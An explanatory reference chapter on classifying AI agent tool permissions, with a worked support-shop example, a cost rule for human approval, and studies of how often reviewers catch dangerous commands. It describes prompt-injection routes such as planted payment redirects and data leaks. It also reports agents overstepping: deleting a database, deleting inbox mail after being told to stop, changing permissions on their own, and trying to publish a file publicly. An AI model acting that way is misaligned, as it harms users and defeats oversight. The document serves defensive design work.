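|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | The tool only reads | false |
| destructiveHint | The tool may delete or damage data | true |
| idempotentHint | Repeating the same call has no further effect | false |
| openWorldHint | The tool reaches systems outside its own environment | true |

The third annotation matters when a connection fails and leaves it unclear whether a call went through. If issue_refund checks whether the order already has a refund, the harness can safely retry the call. Otherwise, a second attempt may pay the customer twice.

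If a tool's author supplies no annotations, a harness that follows the defaults will treat the tool as able to change and destroy data and reach outside systems.

All four annotations are hints, and the protocol doesn't guarantee that they are accurate. Under the protocol, client software should never base decisions about tool use on annotations from an untrusted server. An attacker who writes a tool that steals files can mark it read-only. An honest author can mislabel a tool by mistake, or change what it does and forget to update the label.

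Even an accurate label may not be enough for an organisation to decide a tool's class. The tool's developer knows what it does to the developer's own system, but not what data the buyer will store there or which other tools the buyer's agent has. A read-only tool can return a customer's private messages or a document containing malicious instructions, yet *Tool Annotations*, documentation from the sales software company Outreach, describes tools that only read data as "safe to auto-approve".

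A draft post on the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog describes a proposed label for tools that can send data out, and another that would distinguish moving a file to the bin from deleting it permanently. According to the Model Context Protocol, its Tool Annotations Interest Group is evaluating six sets of changes. More labels would help honest authors describe their tools better, but they wouldn't make a dishonest author's labels more reliable.

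A sensible policy lets a tool author's label make the tool's class stricter but never looser. Codex already does part of this by asking for approval before it calls any outside tool labelled destructive. To loosen a class, the organisation should test the tool or read its code, then record its own label. That label can be simple. The software developer Willison (2025) describes Tim Kellogg's proposal to colour a tool red if it exposes the agent to untrusted instructions and blue if it can take a critical action.

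### What the six agencies advise

In guidance published in May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies advise organisations to classify agent actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. They recommend requiring a person's approval for any high-impact action and wherever an error would have serious consequences. Their examples are system resets, network egress (sending data out of the network) and the deletion of critical records.

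The people who design or operate the system, not the agent, should decide when approval is necessary. In the invented shop, this rules out an instruction such as "ask a supervisor if the refund seems unusual", because the agent would choose its own permission class. The agent can still ask for help in cases the rules don't cover, as long as it can't exempt itself from the rules.

The agencies treat logs separately, recommending that any request to delete logs or audit records be quarantined until a person has reviewed and approved it. They also recommend running agents in isolated environments with no write access to logs. An organisation can follow both recommendations by forbidding the agent to delete logs but letting it file a deletion request, which a person then carries out from a different account. The agencies similarly advise organisations to prohibit agents from changing their own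 privileges.

A hypothetical case in the guidance shows why approvals and logs are linked. An attacker takes over a minor tool used by a purchasing agent with broad access, then changes contracts and approves payments. These actions run under the agent's trusted identity, so the audit log looks normal and nobody notices for some time. Requiring human approval for each payment could have alerted someone earlier.

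The agencies recommend starting with clearly defined, low-risk tasks and extending the agent's access in stages as evaluations support it. They also suggest checking whether a repetitive task needs an agent, since simplifying or dropping the task may carry less risk.

The agencies say organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which is stricter than most businesses will want. Taken literally, this would keep the invented support agent away from customer records, which it needs for most of its job. The guidance also doesn't define "high impact" or explain how to weigh impact against likelihood, so organisations that apply it have to set their own thresholds.

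### A cost rule for approval

The following rule is one way to set them. It is this reference's own and not a published standard. It uses four quantities:

- *p* is the chance that a call is harmful.
- *L* is the loss if a harmful call runs.
- *d* is the share of harmful calls that a reviewer catches.
- *c* is the cost of one review.

An automatic call has an expected loss of *pL*. If the call needs approval, the reviewer misses a share 1 − *d* of the harmful calls, so the expected loss falls to (1 − *d*)*pL*, but the organisation also pays *c*. Approval is cheaper when

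(1 − d)pL + c < pL,

which simplifies to

dpL > c.

The remaining option is to forbid the call and lose its value, *v*. Forbidding is best when *v* is smaller than both *pL* and (1 − *d*)*pL* + *c*.

In this example, a call has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $20,000 loss, and a review costs $0.50. Without review, the expected loss is $2.00 a call. The table compares catch rates of 89% and 13.6%, both from a study discussed in the section on human approval.

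| Per call | d = 89% | d = 13.6% |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss if automatic | $2.00 | $2.00 |
| Loss that approval prevents | $1.78 | $0.27 |
| Remaining loss plus cost of review | $0.72 | $2.23 |
| Cheaper of the two classes | Human-approved | Automatic |
| Forbid if the call is worth less than | $0.72 | $2.00 |

Approval is worthwhile here only if reviewers catch more than 25% of harmful calls. With the weaker reviewers, the shop would spend $0.50 to prevent $0.27 of loss. Without approval, each call still has an expected loss of $2.00, so the automatic class isn't safe either. If a call is worth $1.50 to the shop, the tool is worth keeping with good reviewers, but having poor ones is a reason to forbid it.

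The review cost *c* should include the reviewer's wages, customers' waiting time, and the occasional rejection of calls that were fine. The loss *L* should include harm to customers, even when the organisation never has to pay for it.

The rule needs an accurate estimate of *p*, but a new agent has no history to base one on. In the example, approval isn't worth $0.50 even with a perfect reviewer if the true chance is 1 in 100,000, but it is worth it even with the weaker reviewers if the chance is 1 in 1,000. A few thousand calls without an incident aren't enough to show which estimate is right. If the true chance is 1 in 10,000 and the calls are independent, the chance of no harmful call in the first 5,000 is about 61%. Until there is better evidence, it makes sense to try several values of *p* and choose the stricter class if the results differ.

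Expected loss is also the wrong measure for a catastrophe. A 1 in 10 million chance of losing $20 million has the same expected loss as the example, $2.00 a call. A large company might survive losing $20 million, but a small shop would close, however much it had saved on reviews. For losses of this kind, the organisation should set a limit that no calculation can override, then forbid the call or remove the access that makes the loss possible.

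The rule also fails when an attacker can repeat a call, because *p* is only valid if harmful calls arrive at a steady rate. Someone who can make the agent request bad refunds will keep trying. If a reviewer catches 89% of harmful calls and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of ten attempts gets through is 1 − 0.89^10, or about 69%. Having the reviewer report the first attempt and the harness then block the account would do more good than a slightly higher catch rate.

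### The invented shop's eight tools

The criteria and the cost rule lead to this first classification:

| Tool | Class | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| search_help_articles | Automatic | It reads pages that are already public |
| read_customer_record | Automatic | The agent needs it for most tickets, and its credential opens only the current customer's record |
| draft_reply | Automatic | The draft stays inside the shop, and staff can change or delete it |
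| send_email | Human-approved | The message leaves the shop for an address the model chose, and nobody can reliably recall it |
| issue_refund | Human-approved | It pays out money that the shop may not recover |
| run_database_query | Human-approved | One query could expose every customer's data |
| delete_customer_record | Forbidden | The loss may be permanent and may fall on the customer |
| edit_permissions | Forbidden | It could remove the limits on every other tool |

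The read_customer_record tool can be automatic only because its credential limits which records it can open. If it could open any record, a stranger could ask the agent about someone else's order. Requiring approval might not prevent this, because a reviewer who saw only a customer number might not notice, and approval would delay nearly every ticket.

Requiring approval for send_email takes a lot of staff time because most tickets end with a reply. At first, the agent will save staff the time of writing replies, but they will still have to read each one before approving it. Starting with approval follows the agencies' advice to extend access in stages, and the shop can make the tool automatic later if its records support the change.

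For issue_refund, the possible loss is mostly the amount of the refund, so the cost rule gives a threshold in dollars. Suppose one refund in 100 is wrong and a review costs $0.50. Review then saves more than it costs for refunds above about $56 if reviewers catch 89% of the wrong ones, and above about $368 if they catch 13.6%. The shop could put smaller refunds in a different class, but it should review all refunds until it knows how often the agent is wrong.

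Some customers will ask the shop to delete their data, and the law may require it to comply. That does not justify letting the agent delete records, because a forged request could destroy a real customer's history. Deletion requests are probably rare, so a member of staff can confirm who is asking and delete the record.

The classification of run_database_query is the least certain. A support supervisor may not be able to tell a harmless query from a dangerous one, so her approval would stop few dangerous queries. Someone who can read the query language should approve them instead, and the tool's credential should be read-only and give no access to the agent's log. If no such person is available, the shop should forbid the tool, since the agent can answer most tickets from the customer's record.

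## Tools whose risk depends on arguments, data and other tools

The invented shop's first classification gives each tool a single class. This works for delete_customer_record, which does only one thing, but works poorly for run_database_query, which may count yesterday's orders in one query and return every customer's address in the next.

Other general tools have the same problem. A shell can list a folder or erase it. A web request can fetch a delivery estimate or send a customer's phone number to a stranger's server. With a browser tool, the harness may receive only the screen position of a click, which could open a menu or confirm a purchase. Making the whole tool automatic lets the worst calls run unchecked, while forbidding it blocks the harmless calls too. Requiring human approval for every call lets a reviewer allow the harmless ones and stop the rest, but she spends most of her time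 on calls that needed no review.

### Rules that match arguments

An argument rule applies to a call only if the call's arguments pass a test. In Claude Code, the allow rule `Bash(git log *)` covers commands that show a project's history in Git, a program that tracks versions of code. The words before the asterisk determine which commands match, so the rule `Bash(git *)` covers every Git command, including those that publish code.

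One line of shell can contain several commands, so the harness has to split the line before checking it against permission rules. According to Anthropic, Claude Code runs a compound command without asking only if every part is allowed, but a deny or ask rule applies if any part matches. Similarly, when a path is a link to another file, an allow rule must match both the requested path and the file it leads to, while a deny rule needs to match only one of them. If Claude Code can't fully parse a command, it asks for approval.

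Even with careful matching, the text of a command doesn't fully show what the command will do. Anthropic warns that a deny or ask rule for the shell covers the form in which the model usually writes a command and isn't a security boundary around the program. For example, a rule meant to limit a download program to one website might match commands that contain the site's address, but the same request can be written in other ways, and the site can redirect it elsewhere. Anthropic suggests denying the shell's network programs and giving the agent a separate web-fetching tool whose rules match the host name. An agent with a shell may still find another way to reach the network, so a limit that has to hold also needs the sandbox.

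Structured arguments are easier to check. In issue_refund, the amount is a number in a known field. Claude Code's deny and ask rules can match a named argument of a built-in tool, but its allow rules can't, because one acceptable value doesn't show that the whole call is safe. For example, a $40 refund can still go to the wrong card. The deny and ask rules compare text, either exactly or with a wildcard, so they can't check whether an amount is below $50. They also never match an argument that the model leaves out. Enforcing a $50 limit takes a few lines of code, in a hook or in the refund tool itself, and whoever writes the code has to decide what happens when the amount is missing or in another currency.

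### Allowing an interpreter allows almost everything

The rule `Bash(python:*)` lets an agent do nearly everything that its account and sandbox permit, even though the rule names only one program. Python is an interpreter, a program that runs other programs, so the agent can write a script that deletes files, contacts a server or starts any other command. Deny rules for shell commands don't cover what the script does. Allowing one particular script is much safer, provided the agent can't edit it.

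Rules like this are common. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 49.5% of active command-line users had manually created an allow rule for the shell as of June 2026. 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% had interpreter rules, which Anthropic calls essentially equivalent in practice. Anthropic doesn't specify whether those two figures are shares of all active users or only of those who had written a shell rule, so the share of active users with a rule that allows nearly anything could be 48%, which is almost everyone who wrote a shell rule, or about 24%.

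Anthropic published these figures to argue for replacing approval prompts with an automated reviewer, so it had a reason to emphasise them. Still, counting rules in settings files is easier than judging whether an action was harmful, and I see no strong reason to doubt the totals. The figures cover programmers, who can remove a prompt by writing a rule. A support agent's rules usually come from an administrator, who has less to gain from removing prompts.

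Claude Code's auto mode, which uses the automated reviewer, ignores allow rules broad enough to let arbitrary code run. However, the rules stay in the settings file and apply again as soon as the user switches to another mode, so an organisation that finds such rules should delete them.

### The same call in different contexts

Two tool calls can have identical-looking arguments but different risks. A push, which sends code from a programmer's machine to a shared repository, is routine if the repository is private to the team but can leak the company's code if it is public. The command may refer to the repository by a short nickname, which doesn't show who can read it. Anthropic therefore has Claude Code check whether the destination is public, private or trusted before the push runs. The automated reviewer also receives the repository's current state before a command runs that could discard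 unsaved work.

In one incident inside the company, an upload of a report to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The content hadn't changed, and publishing a file is ordinary for a coding agent, but the automated reviewer blocked the call because of the destination.

The purpose of a tool call can matter as much as its destination. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) describes a hypothetical invoice-processing agent that notices a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that its work can continue. If the vendor and the amount are both within the agent's limits, a rule that checks only arguments would allow the payment. But renewing means signing a contract, which was never part of the task. OpenAI proposes limiting the agent's authority to the task and requiring separate approval for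 a new commitment.

A rule that depends on context needs a reliable source for its facts. At every push, the harness should look up who can read the repository instead of relying on the model's description. In the invented shop, the customer's record is better evidence of the customer's address than a message is, unless an impostor has recently changed the record.

### Harmless tools that combine into a leak

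Separate checks on each tool can miss what the tools do together. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three properties that let an attacker steal data when one agent has them all:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning text or images that an attacker could control
- a way to communicate with the outside that could carry the data

An attacker plants an instruction in the untrusted content, and the agent reads it, collects the private data and sends it out. Willison's example is a GitHub tool server that made all three steps possible. It could read public reports that anyone may file, open private repositories, and create pull requests (proposed code changes) that outsiders could read. Even an image request or a link that the user clicks can carry stolen text in its address.

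When researchers report such an attack, the vendor usually fixes it by blocking the route by which data leaves. Nobody does this for users who connect tools from several vendors, so Willison advises them to avoid the combination altogether. He distrusts products that claim to catch 95% of attacks because an attacker can keep looking for the other 5%.

The invented support agent has all three properties because it reads strangers' messages, opens customer records and sends email. The shop could inspect every tool separately and still miss the leak. Eight tools form 28 pairs and 56 groups of three, which is a lot to test by hand, but marking each tool with the properties it supplies takes only eight decisions. OpenAI recommends reviewing each capability alone and in combination, and repeating the review when an update adds an action.

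As Willison later acknowledged, the trifecta covers only data theft. A planted instruction that makes the agent pay a refund steals no data at all. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers this case by widening the properties. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these in one session:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs
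- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally

The rule borrows its form from the project behind Google's Chrome browser. Chromium's *The Rule Of 2* tells programmers to combine at most two of untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege. Meta applies its own version to an imagined email assistant, which could give up any one of the three:

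| Property removed | How the email assistant would work |
|---|---|
| A | It processes mail only from trusted senders |
| B | It runs in a test environment with no sensitive data |
| C | It sends only to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft |

An agent that needs all three in one session must be supervised through human approval or another reliable check. Its properties can also change during a session. For example, an agent might browse the web first, then open internal systems after the harness has permanently disabled its outside communication.

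Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, calls the rule the best practical advice available but objects that Meta's diagram labelled every pair of properties "safe". An agent with A and C can do harm without access to private data, because an attacker can trigger the changes it makes. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B includes every sensitive system, so an agent without B can change only things that don't matter much. Meta also replaced "safe" with "lower risk". Ayzenberg's reply answers the objection, but the organisation must still decide which systems are sensitive, which was already most of the difficulty.

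Meta states that its Rule of Two also doesn't cover an agent's own mistakes. The Replit agent that deleted Lemkin's database had access to sensitive systems (B) and could change their state (C), but the published accounts mention no planted instructions, so it may well have complied with the rule when it deleted the data.

For the invented shop, the rule mostly confirms that the agent needs supervision, because it can't do its job without all three properties. The shop can reduce the risk by limiting how the properties connect. If the agent can open only the current customer's record and write only to that customer, a planted instruction can at worst make it send that customer their own data. This works only if the shop identifies the customer by a login, not by a name in a message.

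### ToolFence: permissions written for one task

Rules for a tool's arguments are usually fixed in advance, but the right recipient or amount depends on the task. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) describes a system that writes new rules for each request and enforces them in ordinary code.

The first step is to build the tool manifest. A language model classifies every tool from descriptions that the operator controls. It assigns each tool an effect, such as READ, FINANCIAL or DELETE, and marks the arguments that matter for permission. For a payment tool, it would mark the recipient and the amount. Descriptions written by outside vendors may influence what the agent proposes, but they never enter the manifest.

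A separate model call then writes the minimum capability plan. It receives the user's request, the manifest and the tools' schemas, and it runs before the agent has read any outside content. Its instructions tell it that mentioning a hotel doesn't authorise a reservation. Each capability in the plan names a tool, says how many times the agent may use it, and binds each argument in one of three ways:

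- An attested value must equal one that appears in the user's request or in a trusted record.
- A derived value must come from the output of a tool that the plan names.
- A free value can be anything, because it doesn't affect permission.

Before each call, a monitor that uses no language model checks the call against the plan. The call runs only if

StageOK ∧ ToolEffectOK ∧ BindOK ∧ (k > 0),

meaning that the task has reached the right stage, the tool and its effect match a capability, the arguments satisfy their bindings, and at least one use remains. The monitor reserves that use before the call runs, so a repeated call can't slip through while the first is unfinished.

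In the paper's example, the user asks the agent to pay $100 to BillPay, but text from another source contains an instruction to send the $100 to Mallory. The tool and the amount are correct, so a list of allowed tools would let the payment through. The monitor compares the recipient with the bound value and blocks the payment because they differ.

If a plan omits a step that turns out to be necessary, a separate model judges whether to add the missing capability, with instructions to refuse when unsure. The agent must then request the call again, and the monitor checks it like any other.

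Li and colleagues tested ToolFence on four collections of attacks. With Qwen3-max, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, the shares of successful attacks were:

| Test | Kind of attack | No defence | ToolFence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Instructions planted in tool results | 21.2% | 0% |
| ASB | Planted instructions and poisoned memory | 40.2% | 4.2% |
| MCPTox | Malicious tool descriptions | 38.1% | 6.1% |
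| AgentLAB | Attacks spread over many steps | 76.3% | 29.4% |

The defence reduced performance modestly. On AgentDojo tasks without an attack, the agent completed 64.3% with the defence and 66.3% without it. In 200 timed runs, the average time rose from 6.31 to 10.3 seconds, or 1.63 times the original. An earlier defence, CaMeL, also stopped every AgentDojo attack, but it took 12.95 times as long as the unprotected agent and completed only 43.1% of the attack-free tasks.

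On ASB with another model, Llama3.3-70B, removing the checks on argument bindings raised the attack success rate from 5.1% to 24.0%. Removing the option to add capabilities, which left the plan fixed, hardly changed the attack success rate but cut the share of tasks completed under attack from 44.3% to 35.8%, lower than with no defence.

In another experiment, Li and colleagues labelled 285 proposed calls as unauthorised. A rule that checked only which tool was called admitted about 89% of them. Adding checks on the source of the arguments, the stage at which the call was made and the number of uses cut this to 1.75%. The stage and use checks accounted for 226 of the refusals, but the researchers had themselves added calls made at the wrong stage and calls that exceeded their allowed uses, so the result depends heavily on how many of each they chose to include.

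The five calls that still got through all came from one task, in which the user's own request named the attacker's account as belonging to a new landlord. The check passed because ToolFence accepts values that appear in the user's request. This is a serious limitation for the invented shop, where the user is a customer who may be lying. The shop would have to bind the refund to its own order and payment records, never to the customer's message.

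In AgentLAB, attackers spread instructions over several records until a harmful step looked like a necessary part of the task, and the reviewing model sometimes granted too much. Those attacks were fixed in advance and designed against a different model, so an attacker who could test attempts against ToolFence might do considerably better. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues let attackers adapt to 12 published defences. Willison reports that the attackers beat most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although the majority had claimed attack success rates near zero. ToolFence wasn't among the 12, and its code check that compares two account numbers should hold up better than a filter that looks for suspicious text, but the models that write the plan and grant exceptions are more exposed.

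### The confused deputy

In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that someone with less authority tricks into using its authority on their behalf. The invented shop's support agent can log in to the payment provider, but a stranger can't. If the stranger's email persuades the agent to pay a refund, the provider receives the shop's valid key and nothing that shows who wanted the payment.

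It helps to send that information with the request. OpenAI writes that a valid credential gives an agent access to a system but doesn't authorise everything the agent could do there. It recommends giving each task a token tied to the agent and to the person or system that started the task. The agent's software exchanges this token for a short-lived credential that works for only one system and one kind of action. In the invented shop, the customer's login would determine which record the agent could open with its credential. A customer could still lie about their own order, because they are entitled to make the request even when their claim is false.

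Subagents make confusion more likely, because each handover can lose track of who asked for what. A safe rule is that a subagent gets only the permissions that its parent has and its own task needs. If *P* is the set of permissions the parent holds and *T* the set the subtask requires, the subagent receives at most

P ∩ T,

the permissions that are in both sets. A subagent that summarises a customer's past messages would get read access to one record and no ability to send email, even though its parent can send email. Claude Code has rules about which subagents an agent may start, but an organisation also has to limit what a subagent can do after it starts. A subagent with a standing credential of its own is a particular risk. If a reporting subagent holds a wider database key than the support agent, the support agent can obtain through it what its own rules forbid.

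Limits on amounts and numbers of uses must apply to all agents combined. If the shop allowed one agent $500 in automatic refunds a day and counted each subagent separately, five subagents could pay out $2,500. ToolFence avoids this by keeping one shared count, so two agents can't both use a permission meant for one call. It also doesn't carry an approval from one task into another, even if the agent's memory records that a person approved something similar.

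A subagent's output should be trusted no more than the material it read. Meta's rule applies to the properties within one session, so three agents could each comply with it while together having everything an attacker needs. For example, one might read customers' mail, the next look up records and the last send replies. A planted instruction can pass from one agent to the next inside a summary. The shop should therefore count the properties across the whole chain, unless the agents exchange only data in a fixed form, such as an order number and one of five complaint types.

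### Splitting three of the support agent's tools

Suppose the invented shop has now reviewed enough refunds to trust its estimate that one in 100 is wrong. It can replace the single classes of three tools with conditions:

| Tool | Condition | Class |
|---|---|---|
| issue_refund | The order's total refunds stay below $50, and the money returns to the original payment method | Automatic |
| issue_refund | The total reaches $50 or more, and the money returns to the original payment method | Human-approved |
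| issue_refund | The money would go anywhere else | Forbidden |
| send_email | The only recipient is the ticket's customer, at an address on file for at least 30 days | Automatic |
| send_email | The customer's address is newer, or the recipient is a courier or supplier on the shop's list | Human-approved |
| send_email | Anyone else is a recipient | Forbidden |
| run_database_query | The query reads prepared tables that contain no customer data | Automatic |
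| run_database_query | The query reads anything else that its credential can open | Human-approved |
| run_database_query | The query changes or deletes data | Forbidden |

The other five tools keep their classes.

The $50 limit is slightly below the $56 at which review by good reviewers paid for itself in the earlier example. The harness uses the shop's payment records to apply the limit to the total refunded on each order, so a second $30 refund on the same order needs approval. Customers may learn the limit and start asking for $49. A cap of 20 automatic refunds a day keeps the daily loss below $1,000 even if all are fraudulent, and further refunds that day wait for a supervisor.

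For send_email, the harness has to check every recipient field, including CC and BCC. A simpler design removes the address from the tool's arguments. The model supplies a ticket number and the text, and the shop's software fills in the customer's address. The agent can still promise the customer a voucher that doesn't exist, but the shop accepts that risk in return for faster replies.

The database rule shouldn't rely on the first word of a query, because in some databases a query that looks read-only can call stored code that makes changes. The read-only credential enforces the ban on changes, and separate credentials can limit automatic queries to the prepared tables. Reads can also slow the database down, so every query needs a time limit.

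The query tool can still make the email tool riskier. An approved query may bring other customers' data into the conversation, and the automatic email rule would then let the agent send that data to the ticket's customer. After such a query, every email on the ticket should need approval.

Before the shop relies on these conditions, it should test edge cases such as a refund of $49.99, a refund of exactly $50, a missing amount, a second refund on the same order, and an email with a hidden copy to an outside address. OpenAI advises testing both the intended path and plausible ways around it. For the shop, that means checking the payment provider and the mail server as well as the harness's log, because the log can show a refusal even when money or a message went out.

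## Human approval and how much it catches

Under the invented shop's new conditions, a person still reviews refunds of $50 or more, unusual emails and most database queries. Whether this makes the shop safer depends on how many wrong actions that person stops. In one large test, people stopped about one dangerous command in seven.

### What makes an approval meaningful

An approval is meaningful when the person sees the exact action, its target and its consequences, has the time and authority to refuse, and approves only that action. If any of these conditions is not met, clicking "approve" still lets the tool call run, and the approval looks the same in the log as a careful decision.

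Approval prompts often don't show users enough to judge an action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, calls ran under automatic approval. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains.

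A reviewer can see every argument of a tool call and still not see what the call will do. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. Instructions planted in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The tool is permitted, the user has approved the recipient and the file name is ordinary, so a reviewer can spot the problem only if she knows what went into the file.

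A supervisor's time and authority depend more on the employer than on the software. If the hypothetical shop judges its supervisor by how quickly she clears the queue, or makes her justify refusals but not approvals, she will probably approve more requests.

### Approval, supervision and later review

Besides approving actions, a person can supervise the agent as it works and interrupt it if necessary, or review what it did afterwards. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), 69.2% of the software practitioners surveyed said they interrupt, redirect or stop an agent when necessary, and 52.3% said they check the result once it has finished.

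Only approval holds the call until someone decides. Supervision works if the person notices in time and the agent stops when told. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox without confirming, and continued after she told it to stop. Later review can't prevent the call, but it may allow someone to reverse the damage or prevent a repeat. In the invented shop, an email is sent before a supervisor can interrupt, but a run of 500 wrong refunds might take long enough for her to stop most of them.

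Programmers tend to move from approving an agent's actions to supervising its work as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that newer users of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. More experienced users also interrupt Claude more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops), compared with 5% among users with around 10 sessions.

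Anthropic concludes that experienced users aren't necessarily giving up oversight. That is plausible, but the most common reasons for interrupting had little to do with danger. In 32% of interruptions, the user wanted to supply missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Users who catch these problems may still miss a dangerous action, such as Claude leaking a password.

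On Anthropic's public API, 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks had some form of human involvement, compared with 67% for highly complex ones. People therefore seem to be less involved in the work that is hardest to predict. However, a model made these classifications, and Anthropic can't see whether customers review the calls later in their own systems.

### An approval that works once

Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn't give an AI agent unlimited authority*, by product manager Vivek Vuppala, begins with a test of an agent that could file access requests. A tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day. The agent tried to change the permission itself instead of filing a request.

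Vuppala proposes that each approval cover one specific action. In his example, an employee, Emily, asks for permission to view one dashboard. When she confirms, the software records the agent, her account, the dashboard and the one permitted action, submitting a single request for viewing access. The record expires if the agent doesn't use it, and the request system accepts it only once. If the connection fails and the agent repeats the request, it gets the original tracking number instead of creating a second request. A different dashboard or a higher level of access needs a new confirmation.

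A similar record for a refund at the invented shop might look like this:

```json
{
  "approval": "A-7719",
  "agent": "support-agent",
  "tool": "issue_refund",
  "input": { "order": "58213", "amount": 65.00 },
  "approved_by": "supervisor-04",
  "expires": "15:30",
  "uses_left": 1
}
```

Just before running the call, the harness checks that the call matches this record and reserves the one remaining use. The expiry time matters because by the next morning the customer may, for example, already have recovered the money through their bank.

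The agent must also be unable to approve its own calls. If it controls a browser where the supervisor is logged in, it can click the approve button, and the log will show her name. For riskier requests, Vuppala recommends a confirmation that the agent can't produce, such as a biometric check or a tap on a passkey (a login key stored on a person's device). The invented shop should put approvals on a page for which the agent has no credential, and it has to keep edit_permissions forbidden, or the agent could make itself a supervisor.

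### How often people approve

In March 2026, Anthropic wrote that users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. It blamed approval fatigue, the decline in attention that comes from answering many requests. By August, Anthropic put the figure at 97%, although users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented. It also found that 62% of users had reduced the number of prompts by either using bypassPermissions mode or clicking "don't ask again" for a shell command, and that 25% of interactive sessions started in bypassPermissions mode.

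A high approval rate is weak evidence that people are careless. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a reviewer who catches every harmful request will approve 99.9% of requests, and one who approves everything without reading it will approve 100%. The rise from 93% to 97% could mean that users became less attentive, but it could also mean that the models made fewer bad requests or that different people were using the product.

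Rejections are also ambiguous, because a user may reject a safe plan when another approach would be faster. Still, the 39% rejection rate suggests that people read plans closely enough to disagree with them.

Of the 107 practitioners who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click something every 10 seconds defeated the point of working faster.

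However, 76.6% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. If they do, they might catch most dangerous requests while approving the rest without reading them. We can't tell from self-reports whether they do, because people who have stopped reading prompts don't know what they have missed.

### The test with 1,053 paid testers

Anthropic tested human approval by planting dangerous commands in a coding study. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work in a specially built environment. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. Auto mode's automated reviewer judged the same commands.

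The testers stopped 143 commands, or 13.6%, and the automated reviewer stopped 937, or 89%. Anthropic also gives the number that only one of them stopped, which is enough to fill in the rest of the table:

| | Automated reviewer blocked | Automated reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The people's miss rate was therefore about 86%, compared with 11% for the automated reviewer. People stopped only six of the 116 commands that the automated reviewer wrongly allowed, or about 5%. Blocking every command that either of them rejected would have raised the number blocked only from 937 to 943. Six cases are too few for a precise estimate, but they don't support the hope that people will catch what the software misses.

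The testers also stopped fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Approval fatigue would produce such a drop. However, Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the position of the planted prompt at random, and testers who click quickly may reach their fiftieth prompt more often. Part of the drop could therefore come from having more fast clickers among the testers who got that far.

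A more serious objection is that the testers weren't working on their own systems. They had little to lose if a command deleted something, so they had less reason to read it than a programmer at work would. They also knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. This could have made them more careful, or led them to assume, correctly, that nothing in the test could do real harm.

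Each tester saw only one planted command, so the study can't show whether some people reliably catch them. Anthropic reports the testers' catch rate but not how often they rejected harmless commands (their false-block rate).

Anthropic published the study in the same announcement as its figures on allow rules, so the same doubt about its interest in the results applies. Anthropic also designed the Claude Code approval prompts that the testers failed to read properly, so the result is partly evidence against those prompts rather than against human approval in general.

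The testers' 13.6% catch rate isn't necessarily a good estimate for a careful supervisor at the invented shop. But chance alone would move it by only about two percentage points either way, and even if working conditions had cut it to a third of its normal value, people would normally miss about 59% of dangerous commands. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems, and in March it wrote that switching to automated review is arguably a step backwards for users who carefully approve every action. The test doesn't measure how many users are that careful.

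### Independent studies

People did much better in Yan's study, in which 113 US residents from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of those actions went beyond the assigned task, and participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the seven. Their decisions varied a lot by action. For example, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21% let it announce publicly that the user was travelling.

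Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to review an agent's requests, half of which were unsafe. Those who saw a conventional prompt stopped 45% of the unsafe ones.

| Study | Reviewers who approved each request | Unsafe requests | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 professional testers | 1 per session | 13.6% |
| Yan | 34 people outside the software industry | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |
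| Hossain and colleagues | 20 volunteers with a conventional prompt | 6 of 12 | 45.0% |

The difference is likely due in part to how common unsafe requests were in the two independent studies. Someone who has just rejected a bad request has a reason to read the next one. Yan's participants also had a short session and read plain descriptions such as "Read recent bank transactions" rather than shell commands. The studies differ in too many ways to separate these causes, but harmful calls are presumably rare in most real deployments, as they were in Anthropic's test.

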